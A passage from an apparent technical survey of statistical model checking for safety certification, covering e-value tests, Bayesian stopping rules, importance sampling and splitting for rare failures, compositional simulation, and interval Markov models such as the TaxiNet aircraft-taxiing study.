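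*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses bets of this kind to check how often a robot ends up closer to an obstacle than its model predicted. The paper's example tests the hypothesis that this happens at least 10% of the time. Each step where it doesn't happen multiplies the capital by 1.05, and each step where it does multiplies the capital by 0.55. If it doesn't happen in the first 62 steps, that is enough to reject the hypothesis.

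The test does not require the steps to be independent, but its conclusion is weaker when the risk changes over time. The hypothesis is that the risk is at least 10% at *every* step, so rejecting it shows only that the risk was below 10% at some step. This limitation does not apply to a batch of identical, independent simulations, because the risk is the same in all of them.

Wald's ratio R is also an e-value. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that a test which stops when such a ratio is large enough is Wald's test without the lower threshold. Such a test can run forever on a bad truck. Low capital doesn't show that the truck is unsafe either. Chugg and colleagues observe that a gambler who never bets keeps exactly $1 whatever the truth is.

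E-values are also convenient when testing is done in stages. If one team reports an e-value of 5, a second team may decide because of that result to run its own independent batch. If that batch gives an e-value of 4, the product is 20, which is enough to reject the hypothesis. Picking the largest of several e-values would not be valid.

We can turn such bets into a confidence sequence by having a separate gambler bet against each possible value of p. We discard a value once its gambler reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval. In the version by Kueffner and colleagues, the gamblers base each bet on the failure rate so far, whereas Wald's test compares two values fixed at the start.

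Being able to stop at any time requires wider intervals. After 12 captures in 1,000 deliveries, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.62% to 2.09%, while a confidence sequence that starts with a uniform prior on p gives 0.30% to 3.09%. An operator who knows in advance how many runs are possible, and will complete them all, does better with the Clopper-Pearson interval.

These ideas have spread quickly. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of reform in statistics, calls them the most technically novel development of the period and notes that companies use them in online experiments. They suit statistical model checking because a simulator can always produce one more run and users naturally watch the results come in.

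### Bayesian statistical model checking

Bayesian methods start with a prior distribution for p and update it after each run. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that p is below the limit, so testing can stop when that probability is high enough. Jha and colleagues introduced the first statistical model checker based on a sequential Bayesian test.

Suppose the operator starts by considering every value of p from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After n clean runs, the posterior probability that p is at most 2% is 1 − 0.98ⁿ⁺¹. It reaches 95% after 148 runs, one fewer than the failure-free test requires. The two calculations measure different things, though, and with another prior their results can differ widely. An operator who expects a failure rate of about 1%, and expresses this as a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, needs only 50 clean runs to reach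 95%, even though the stuck truck would produce 50 clean runs a third of the time.

Jha and colleagues instead use a Bayes factor to decide when to stop. This is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, with each probability averaged over the prior. The test accepts the first hypothesis when the factor exceeds a threshold T, and the second when it falls below 1/T. The two hypotheses can meet at a single value, so there is no indifference region. *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* (2014) explains that Wald's test is the Bayes factor test for the case where p has only two possible values, both equally probable beforehand.

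Zuliani and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 1/T, whatever the prior. Unlike the guarantee of a sound method, this bound is an average over the prior. With T = 100, a 2% limit and the same flat prior, 55 clean runs are enough for a "safe" verdict. The stuck truck has 55 clean runs about 30% of the time, although the stated error limit is 1%. The theorem still holds, because a flat prior assumes that most unsafe trucks fail far more often than this one, for example in 20% or 60% of runs, and those trucks almost never pass. This average is wrong for a safety claim, because trucks that reach final testing are much more likely to be slightly over the limit than far over it.

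The flat prior gives the truck only a 2% probability of being within the 2% limit. The 55 clean runs raise that probability to 68%, so a Bayes factor of 100 doesn't mean the odds are 100 to one that the truck is within the limit.

Bayesians reply that a posterior probability describes this particular system, which is what people want and a confidence level cannot do. For someone who accepts the prior, the reason for stopping also doesn't matter. Zuliani and colleagues concede that the choice of prior is subjective, but argue that this matters little when simulations take little computation, because enough data will outweigh any reasonable prior. The exception is a prior that gives some range of p a probability of zero, since no amount of data can raise that probability. They also note that intervals based on weak priors typically have good coverage, even with few runs.

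Their experiments partly support this. They tested a model of a car's fuel control system with random sensor faults, checking the claim that at least 99% of runs avoid a one-second loss of fuel flow within 100 seconds. With a Bayes factor threshold of 1,000 and a flat prior, they needed 239 runs to accept the claim at one setting of the fault rates, and 1,626 to reject it at another, where the true probability was about 98%. Priors concentrated near the true value reduced these numbers to 201 and 1,463, a small saving for most purposes.

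Jha and colleagues compared their Bayesian test with Wald's on three biological models, after adjusting Wald's indifference region so that the two tests were about equally good at distinguishing the hypotheses. The Bayesian test usually needed fewer simulations. They also tried a misleading prior, which made the test less reliable near the threshold but had little effect further away. However, this prior was mild. It had about the weight of four simulated runs and peaked at 0.5, when the true probability was about 0.34. We can infer little from this result about a strong prior and a failure rate near 1%, where the prior can reduce the number of clean runs needed from 148 to 50.

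A prior can also be useful without the guarantee depending on it. Chugg and colleagues describe a method, pioneered by Herbert Robbins, in which the prior only determines how the gambler bets, and each value of p is tested separately. An operator who expects p to be near 1% can bet accordingly and finish sooner if that is right. A wrong expectation makes the test take longer, but the chance of passing an unsafe truck is still at most 5%.

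## What if failures are too rare to appear in the runs?

The tests described so far work well for limits such as 2% or 0.1%. Suppose instead that the truck's capture probability is one in a million. An error margin of one percentage point is then useless. What matters is the relative standard error, which is the typical error of the estimate divided by p itself. For n runs it is

√((1 − p)/(np)),

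or roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, and at one failure per million runs that means 100 million runs. If each simulated delivery takes one second, the simulation takes more than three years.

The failure-free test needs fewer runs because it only sets an upper limit on the failure probability. About 3 million runs without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the probability is at most one in a million. At the same speed, those runs take 35 days. A limit of one in a billion would take 95 years.

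### What testing alone can establish

Some industries set limits this strict. The most often quoted limit, for civil airliners, is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable. It still leaves about a 10% chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

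They argue that testing cannot show that software meets such a limit. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and the observer had no earlier opinion about that rate. The probability that it survives another t hours is then

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

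An observer with good reasons to trust the program could start from a more favourable prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate the prior an observer would need in order to conclude, after a test of only 1,000 hours, that the program has an even chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already give the program a 46% chance of surviving that long before the test. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

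Even with many copies tested at once, a rare failure can take too long to appear. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

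Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one execution in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three executions in a trillion. At one execution per second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as 1% per hour. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take the same impractical amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

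Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. They point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and detects every failure. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

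### Importance sampling

In a simulation, engineers can also use importance sampling, which changes the probabilities of the random events to make failures common and then corrects the result for the change.

In a simple example, a pursuer picks up a truck's trail after departure with probability 0.001. If the pursuer has the trail, it catches the truck with probability 0.001. The truck arrives safely unless it is caught. The capture probability is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

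Now simulate the truck with both probabilities raised to 0.5, so that a quarter of the runs end in capture. Give each captured run a weight, called its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that run in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. Here it is

(0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 0.000004.

Runs without a capture count as zero. The estimate of p is the sum of the weights divided by the total number of runs. If 250 of 1,000 runs end in capture, each with a weight of 0.000004, the estimate is 250 × 0.000004/1,000, or one in a million.

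The correction works for any altered model in which every possible failure can still happen. A failing run with probability P in the original model and Q in the altered one contributes Q × P/Q = P to the average. Adding these contributions over all failing runs gives p.

In this example, 1,000 runs give a relative standard error of about 5.5%, and 300 runs are enough to reach 10%, which would take 100 million runs by plain sampling. The best possible altered model would make every run fail, with the failing runs in the same proportions as in the original model. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer, but building such a model generally requires already knowing p.

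Engineers therefore look for a good approximation. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) distinguishes altering each transition probability separately from altering whole classes of transitions together, which is more tractable but may not produce a good altered model. The cross-entropy method often starts with a milder version of the failure, such as the pursuer coming within a kilometre, and adjusts the parameters in stages as the target becomes stricter. Larsen and Legay (2018), in *Statistical Model Checking the 2018 Edition!*, report that tuning a small set of parameters in this way can make simulation many orders of magnitude more efficient.

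### A failure mode that the altered model misses

Suppose there is also a three-in-a-million chance that the gang ambushes the truck as it leaves the depot. The true capture probability is now four in a million. An engineer who has not thought of ambushes raises the two pursuit probabilities to 0.5 as before and leaves the ambush probability unchanged.

A batch of 1,000 runs then contains no ambush 99.7% of the time. The estimate is about one in a million, only a quarter of the true value, and its narrow 95% interval of about 0.89 to 1.11 in a million makes it look precise. In the other 0.3% of batches, an ambush occurs. Its weight is 1, which is 250,000 times the weight of an ordinary capture, so the estimate jumps to about one in a thousand. These rare high estimates make the average across batches correct, even though almost every batch gives an estimate that is far too low.

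Adding more runs does not quickly expose the problem. A batch of 100,000 runs still has a 74% chance of containing no ambush, and if it contains none, its interval around the wrong value is ten times narrower.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen in a simple case where failure occurs at either end of a bell curve and the altered model favours only one. The paper also tests a two-dimensional problem with two main ways to fail. A basic cross-entropy method found only one and gave estimates about 50% too low, though its reported relative error was below 5% in all but the most extreme setting.

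Importance sampling can also mislead without missing a failure mode entirely. *Dynamic importance sampling for uniformly recurrent markov chains* describes "rogue" trajectories, which are rare under the altered model but have huge weights. In one of its experiments, a traditional scheme gave narrow confidence intervals, none of which contained the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which uses importance sampling to estimate how often language models produce rare failures, also faces this problem and calls it "under-coverage".

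### Importance splitting

Importance splitting divides the path to failure into levels and restarts simulations from the runs that get furthest, without changing the model's probabilities. For the truck, the six levels could be the pursuer coming within 5 km, 2 km, 1 km, 500 m and 100 m, and then capturing it. If the probability of reaching each level from the one before is 0.1, the capture probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

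*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the version with fixed levels. The simulator starts a set number of runs, say 1,000, and stops each one when it reaches the first level or can no longer reach it. It saves the complete state of every run that succeeds. Another 1,000 runs then start from those saved states, reusing them as needed, and try to reach the second level. This continues up to the last level. The estimate of p is the product of the success rates at each level.

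In the ideal case, where every saved state at a level has the same chance of reaching the next, six levels with 1,000 runs each give a relative standard error of about 23%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 5,400 runs per level, a total of 32,400, each covering only part of a delivery. Importance sampling needed fewer runs in the two-step example, but it required someone to design an altered model.

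Someone has to decide what counts as getting closer to failure, usually by choosing an importance function, which gives each state a score. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) explains that software can derive one automatically by searching backwards from the failure states and counting the fewest transitions from each state to failure. This count can be misleading when timing matters. Two states with the same broken components may differ greatly in how close they are to failure, because a repair is nearly finished in one and has just begun in the other. Dengler and colleagues take the possible remaining times into account and stop runs that can no longer reach failure before the deadline. In their experiments, this made the estimates substantially more accurate.

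If the levels are too far apart, all the runs may fail to reach the next one, which makes the estimate zero. If they are too close together, the simulator spends much of its time saving and restarting. Software can use trial runs to estimate the chance of moving up from each score and place the levels accordingly. Adaptive methods choose the levels during the simulation, for example by setting the next level at the score that the best 10% of runs have reached.

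Splitting can also miss the ambush. An ambushed truck goes straight from a low score to capture, so runs that start from "within 1 km" provide no information about ambushes. Only the runs from the depot can provide it, and 1,000 of them will almost certainly contain no ambush. In the two-dimensional test by Arief and colleagues, adaptive splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

### Which guarantees survive

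Plain sampling needs only a simulator, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is valid for any number of runs. Importance sampling also needs the probability of each sampled run under both the original and altered models, which a simulator may not provide. Splitting requires saving and restoring the simulator's entire state, which is usually impossible with physical tests.

The confidence intervals also carry weaker guarantees. In the two-step example, every captured run had the same weight, so the operator could still apply Clopper-Pearson to the number of captures and multiply the result by that weight. Weights normally differ from run to run, so binomial intervals don't apply. Most methods instead use asymptotic intervals, whose coverage approaches 95% as the number of runs grows but may be much lower for any given number of runs.

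Larsen and Legay write that simulation alone cannot usefully bound the variance of an importance-sampling estimate, and they present splitting as a way around this. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) likewise says that splitting has useful confidence intervals. But these intervals are generally asymptotic, and the ambush shows that they can mean very little when the runs have missed a failure mode.

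Both methods can still support a sound claim that a system is *dangerous*. Their estimates are never negative and, in their standard forms, equal p on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that such an estimate is at least 20 times p is no more than 5%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that p is more than a twentieth of the estimate. There is no corresponding upper limit on p, which a safety claim needs.

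An upper limit is possible if no weight can be too large. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a fraction α of their samples from a distribution that favours failures and the rest from the original one. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). They prove that, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)(1 − α)),

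where Z and V are the mean and variance of the weighted outcomes. On a model of a car braking behind another, their limit approached the true failure probability faster than the binomial limit did. Ten times as many samples reduced the gap about tenfold, compared with about threefold for the binomial limit.

This does not help much with a limit of one in a million. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 17/n, so the operator needs more than 17 million runs, while the failure-free test needs 3 million. A sharper inequality would reduce the number, but not below about 6 million. If half of the runs come from the original model, an unsuspected failure mode with probability one in a million turns up in one run in two million, and it takes about 6 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it concentrates on failures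 that engineers already know how to produce, so it does not reduce the number needed to rule out other failures.

Engineers can still bound the probability of rare failures if they make an assumption about which conditions cause them. Arief and colleagues assume that if a combination of disturbances causes a crash, so does any combination that is at least as extreme in every respect. Each safe simulation then shows that all conditions milder in every respect are also safe. They train a neural network to learn a region that is certain to contain every condition not shown to be safe, and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that region, which gives an upper limit on the failure probability.

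They applied this to an automated car following a human driver for 60 seconds. Their method needed 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. Plain sampling would have taken an estimated 3.7 months. The guarantee depends on the assumption, though, and they say only that the driving example is close to satisfying it. Their method for finding the main ways the system can fail also assumes normally distributed disturbances.

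### Long scenarios built from short ones

Simulating a long drive takes a lot of time even when failures are common. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) divide the drive into a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. They simulate each part separately and combine the results to estimate what would happen on a longer route.

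The success rates for the straight road and the intersection cannot simply be multiplied. A requirement such as "no more than one near-stop" depends on what happened earlier, so the method counts near-stops along the way. The car may also enter the intersection faster after a straight road than it did in the separate intersection runs. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to intersection runs whose starting conditions resemble those at the end of the straight road. The method estimates the distributions of both sets of conditions from the simulated data. It assumes that these distributions overlap and that the car's controller responds only to the current state.

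The experiments covered seven routes and four requirements, or 28 combinations. Pomalapally and colleagues compared 1,000 complete runs of each route with estimates built from 1,000 runs of each part. For one five-part route, the two estimated probabilities of meeting a limit on slow driving were 0.3820 and 0.3819. The largest difference was 0.116, on a route with its parts in random order, where the starting conditions did not match well enough.

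The combined estimates were less reliable for small probabilities. On a route with a straight road, a roundabout and a curve, the car failed to make a required sustained turn in 3.7% of complete runs, but the combined estimate was 0.4%. In another case, which limited near-stops, the combined estimate of the failure rate was 4.9%, while complete runs gave 2.3%. Errors this large would determine whether the delivery truck appears to meet its 2% limit. The 28 cases also included no truly rare events.

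The combined method had 15 minutes of simulation time for each of the four parts, while complete runs had 15 minutes in total. It produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, although its runs were shorter. Its estimates differed by 0.029 on average from its own 1,000-run results, compared with 0.039 for complete runs. These differences measure how quickly each method's estimates settle, not any lasting error in the combined estimates. When both methods had the same total simulation time, the differences were nearly equal, at 0.038 for the combined method and 0.039 for complete runs. The combined method's main advantage is that engineers can reuse the same short runs for many routes.

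The method combines estimates, and its correction for starting conditions is valid only asymptotically, so the result for the whole route has no sound confidence level. An operator could instead add together sound limits for the parts, but this takes many more runs. To show with 95% confidence that a ten-part route fails at most 1% of the time, the operator could show with 99.5% confidence that each part fails at most 0.1% of the time. This takes 5,296 runs per part without a failure, or almost 53,000 short runs in total. Testing the whole route takes 299 runs without a failure, equivalent to 2,990 short ones. Testing the parts would take less work only if the operator reused the results for about 18 routes or more, and the limits would apply to those routes only if trucks entered each part under the conditions in which it was tested.

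## What if the model's probabilities are estimates, or some choices are left open?

The exact calculation in the first section used known transition probabilities, but in practice someone has to measure them. Suppose the operator has records of 1,000 junction crossings, and the pursuer caught the truck at five of them. The observed risk is 0.5% per crossing, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%.

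A delivery that crosses ten such junctions ends in capture with probability 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰, where r is the risk per crossing. With r = 0.5%, this probability is 4.9%. At the two ends of the interval for r, it is 1.6% and 11%. The records are therefore consistent both with a risk below the operator's 2% limit and with a risk more than five times that limit.

More simulation can't establish the real risk. A million simulated deliveries with r set to 0.5% would give an interval of about 4.85% to 4.93%, but the real risk could still be 1.6% or 11%. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about a model's execution, such as where the wind will carry a drone on its next flight, from uncertainty about the model itself, such as how often strong winds blow. Extra simulated runs help only with the first kind.

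In some models, small errors in the estimated probabilities also cause large errors in the result. Suppose the pursuer starts 20 blocks behind the truck, and each minute the gap shrinks by one block with probability 0.45 or grows by one with probability 0.55. With no time limit, the pursuer eventually catches the truck with probability (0.45/0.55)²⁰, or 1.8%. If the probability of the gap shrinking is 0.46 instead, the capture risk is 4.0%. A record of 1,000 minutes would only narrow the probability of the gap shrinking to between 0.42 and 0.48, which leaves a capture risk between 0.14% and 23%. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) warn that estimation errors compound during model checking in ways that are unknown but probably significant.

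### Carrying the uncertainty through the model

FACT, a tool Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson presented in 2016, computes a confidence interval for the property itself from observed transition counts. Its main input is a parametric Markov chain, in which letters stand for the unknown transition probabilities. The user also supplies the property, a confidence level, and the number of times each transition occurred in the data.

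*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) divides the method into three stages, which the stuck truck example can illustrate. Let c and d be the probabilities of capture and arrival in one step. Suppose the operator has observed 1,000 steps, of which 20 ended in capture, 900 in arrival, and 80 with the truck still stuck.

The first stage computes an interval for each parameter. The operator wants 95% confidence overall, so c and d share the 5% error allowance and each gets a 97.5% interval. These are 1.14% to 3.24% for c and 87.7% to 92.0% for d. The second stage solves the model with the letters left in, which gives a formula for the capture probability:

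p = c/(c + d).

The third stage finds the smallest and largest values of this formula over the two intervals. The capture probability is highest, at 3.6%, when c is as large as possible and d is as small as possible, and lowest, at 1.2%, in the opposite case. By the union bound, both intervals contain the true parameter values with probability at least 95%, and whenever they do, p lies between 1.2% and 3.6%.

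Splitting the allowance among 100 parameters makes each interval only about 80% wider than it would be with one parameter. Letting every parameter take its worst value at once usually loses more precision, and such a combination is unlikely in a large model.

Some parameters can also matter much more than others. Here, a small error in c changes p about 45 times as much as an equal error in d. An operator who knows this beforehand can give c nearly all of the allowance, say 4.9 of the 5 percentage points, which narrows the result to between 1.3% and 3.4%. Badings develops a similar sensitivity analysis, based on partial derivatives, to reduce the data that learning methods need.

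A formula is also useful during operation. Zhao and colleagues point out that engineers can do the slow symbolic calculation before a robot's mission, then substitute new parameter values as data arrive. But the formula can become enormous.

### An aircraft guided by a neural network

*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of confidence analysis to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image.

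No one can write down the probability of every image the camera might take, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network in the model with a table of error rates. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers and counted how often it gave each estimate. The counts for heading were as follows.

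| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

TaxiNet was correct for 67.5% of the straight headings, 95.7% of the left ones and 51.6% of the right ones. These shares became transition probabilities, so when the modelled aircraft is heading straight, for example, the controller receives "left" with probability 0.304. The whole system became a small Markov chain once a similar table for position and simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement were added.

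The team checked two safety properties its industrial partner had chosen. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because beyond that it would leave the taxiway, and its heading must never deviate by more than 35 degrees, because the aircraft would then be hard to manoeuvre. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight.

The paper plots the resulting probabilities as curves. Solving its published model for four time steps gives a probability of about 0.9% for leaving the taxiway and 1.7% for turning too far. These are low for a network that misreads a third of straight headings, because the controller gets a new estimate at every step and one wrong estimate alone rarely causes a failure. They are still high for an aircraft, since a 0.9% risk adds up to about 17% over 20 stretches of four steps, each starting on the line and straight.

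FACT then gave confidence intervals for the same four steps, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. All the intervals lie below 4% for leaving the taxiway and below 6% for turning too far. FACT could not get beyond four steps within two hours, although the model checker PRISM calculated the point value for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short period sufficient because the system only steers between successive waypoints, which a separate planner supplies.

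The intervals don't cover transitions that never occurred in the data, because the TaxiNet analysis treated them as impossible. This matters for safety. TaxiNet never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but the 95% upper limit on the probability of that error is still 0.14%, and an aircraft that steers the wrong way could be in serious trouble. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* gives the possibility of unobserved rare transitions as the reason for using intervals instead of point estimates. Leaving these transitions out gives up some of that protection, and the stated confidence level holds only if they really are impossible.

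### The run-time guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects suspicious images while the system is running. They searched TaxiNet's internal neuron values for patterns that tend to accompany an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system discards the estimate and takes another image. After a set number of failed checks in a row, it stops and hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot.

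Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. The team recalculated the error rates from these images alone and solved the model again. The guard roughly halved both risks over four steps, to about 0.4% for leaving the taxiway and 0.8% for turning too far. The confidence intervals also narrowed, even though they were based on fewer images.

The true abort rate could be much higher than the model's. In the model, each new image fails the check with probability 17.9%, regardless of whether the previous one failed, so the five failures in a row that lead to an abort have a probability of only 0.02%. But a real camera takes its next image in the same light and with the same dirt on the lens, so failures are likely to cluster.

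TaxiNet's estimation errors raise the same concern. The model draws a new error at each step, based only on the aircraft's current position and heading. If glare makes the network wrongly detect a left turn, it may repeat the error over several images, and the controller will keep correcting in the wrong direction. The team also modelled position and heading errors as independent of each other for simplicity, and noted that a joint table would be more precise.

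Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays the same over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. Even when both assumptions hold, the result is an average over conditions, which they describe as an "average-case" analysis. A follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), shows how much accuracy can vary between the conditions that such an average combines. For a centred aircraft heading straight, TaxiNet gave the correct estimate for 964 bright images and made its most common heading error on 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621.

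The industrial partner cared more about trends than exact probabilities because the system was at an early stage, and it used the error tables to retrain the network. That seems a sensible use of the study. The study shows which perception errors matter for the aircraft's path and that the guard helps, but the missing transitions and independence assumptions make its percentages unsuitable as safety limits.

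### Adding expert knowledge

Some transitions have hardly any data. Zhao and colleagues studied underwater robots that turn valves, and noted that engineers usually redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The current design then has only a record of failure-free operation. For these transitions, Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed for safety-critical software to determine what such a record can rigorously support.

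More common events provide enough data to combine with expert opinion. An expert who can't justify one exact prior may still be able to give a range. Suppose an expert puts the risk per junction crossing between 0.2% and 1%, and wants this opinion to count as much as 100 to 500 observed crossings. After five captures in 1,000 crossings, the method of Zhao and colleagues gives estimates from 0.40% to 0.67%. After 30 captures, the range is 2.1% to 2.8%. The second range is wider because the data conflict with the expert's opinion, so the extra width is a useful warning.

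The width of this range reflects how much the choice of prior matters and leaves out the chance variation in the data. It can therefore be misleading as a measure of estimation error, which is how Zhao and colleagues use it. If the expert's opinion is given the weight of only one crossing, five captures in 1,000 give a range so narrow that both ends round to 0.50%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data is 0.16% to 1.16%.

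Estimates can also pass from one model to another. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman et al., 2025) describes a robot arm that helps a person put on a coat. One model calculates the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds. Another calculates how reliably a neural network recognises whether the person is comfortable. Both results become transition probabilities in a third model, which is used to choose between dressing the person quickly and slowly. The parameters at the start of this chain come from data, expert knowledge or both, and errors in them affect the final choice.

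### A range of policies

So far, the truck has had a fixed policy. If some of its choices are still open, there is no single failure probability to estimate. Suppose the truck can take the highway, with a 1% risk of capture, or a back road. The first stretch of the back road has a 0.5% risk and leads to a closed bridge. There the truck can wait, with a further risk of 3%, or make a detour, with a further risk of 0.8%. The capture probability is 1% for the highway, 1.3% for the back road with the detour, and 3.5% for the back road with the wait.

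A simulator still has to choose an option at each junction. If it chooses each option with equal probability, the truck is captured in about 1.7% of runs, so with enough runs the operator would conclude that the truck meets the 2% limit. That conclusion is correct for a truck that flips a coin at each junction, but it doesn't apply to one that always waits at the bridge.

Model checkers therefore calculate the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies. The lowest, 1% here, is the relevant one if the designer controls the choices and will program the truck to follow the best policy. The highest, 3.5%, is the relevant one if someone else makes them, such as a dispatcher who may send the truck either way. (If the truck and an opponent both make choices, the model becomes a stochastic game.)

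The standard algorithm, value iteration, starts by giving capture the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then repeatedly updates each state's value. For each available action, it averages the values of the possible next states, and it keeps the highest average to find the worst case or the lowest to find the best. After i rounds of the worst-case calculation, a state's value is the highest probability of capture within i steps. For the stuck truck, which has no choices, the values are 2%, 2.16%, 2.173% and so on, approaching 2.174%.

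These values approach the answer from below, so stopping early understates the risk. Kueffner and colleagues note that a more involved calculation also gives upper bounds that fall towards the answer. The algorithm can then stop once the two bounds are close enough.

For large models, one can also pick policies at random and simulate each one. But 20 junctions with three options each allow about 3.5 billion policies, and only one of those may be the worst. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, this approach guarantees a nearly optimal result only if good policies are common, and even then it bounds the answer on only one side.

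### Interval Markov decision processes

An interval MDP handles both open choices and estimated probabilities. It gives each transition a range of possible probabilities, and the model checker looks for the worst or best case over every combination of probabilities that adds up to 1.

Suppose that in one step the truck is captured with a probability between 1% and 3%, delayed with a probability between 5% and 15%, and arrives with a probability between 85% and 92%. To find the worst case, the algorithm first gives each outcome its minimum, which adds up to 91%. It then assigns the remaining 9 percentage points, starting with the most dangerous outcome. It adds 2 points to capture, which brings it to its maximum of 3%, and the other 7 to delay, which brings it to 12%. Arrival stays at 85%. Value iteration uses these probabilities for its update and repeats the process for every state, action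 and round.

The intervals can change which policy is best. Suppose road A had five captures in 1,000 crossings and road B had 60 in 10,000. Road A looks safer, at 0.5% against 0.6%. But the 95% interval for A extends to 1.16%, while the interval for B ends at 0.77%. An operator who wants the lowest guaranteed risk chooses B. (Both 95% intervals are correct at once with a probability of at least 90%.)

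Interval MDPs have been popular for perception systems because they can represent each uncertain error rate as an interval. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals for a vision system's errors and divides the error allowance among the system's possible estimates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) widens its intervals further, by an amount that depends on the steepness of a fitted curve of detection probabilities.

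An interval MDP can be too pessimistic when the same unknown probability appears in several places. Suppose failure requires fog at the first junction and clear weather at the second, and fog occurs independently at each with the same probability q, between 0.3 and 0.7. The failure probability is q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%. An interval MDP lets the fog probability differ between the junctions, so its worst case combines a 70% chance of fog at the first with a 70% chance of clear weather at the second, which gives 49%. A parametric model, such as the ones FACT uses, keeps q the same at both junctions but is harder to solve.

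### Learning an MDP from samples

If the operator can experiment with the system, an algorithm can build the interval MDP from sampled transitions. It computes an interval for each transition probability and solves the resulting model for lower and upper bounds on the answer. If the bounds are too far apart, it collects more samples. The result is probably approximately correct, in the sense explained in the first section.

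The guarantee also covers the policy that the algorithm finds. If all the intervals are correct, the bounds hold for every policy at once, so searching for a good policy does not lower the confidence level. By contrast, an operator who tests several policies on whole runs has to correct for the number of policies tested.

The number of transitions does affect the confidence. If a model has 1,000 transitions and the overall error allowance is 5%, the simplest method allows an error of 0.005% for each. By Hoeffding's inequality, each transition then needs just under three times as many samples to get an interval of the same width as it would if it were the only one.

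Meggendorfer and colleagues found two main ways to get more from the same data. One is to replace Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper-Pearson interval. If a transition occurs five times in 1,000 samples and its interval is allowed a 0.1% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 25 times as many samples to give an upper limit as close to the observed rate as Clopper-Pearson's.

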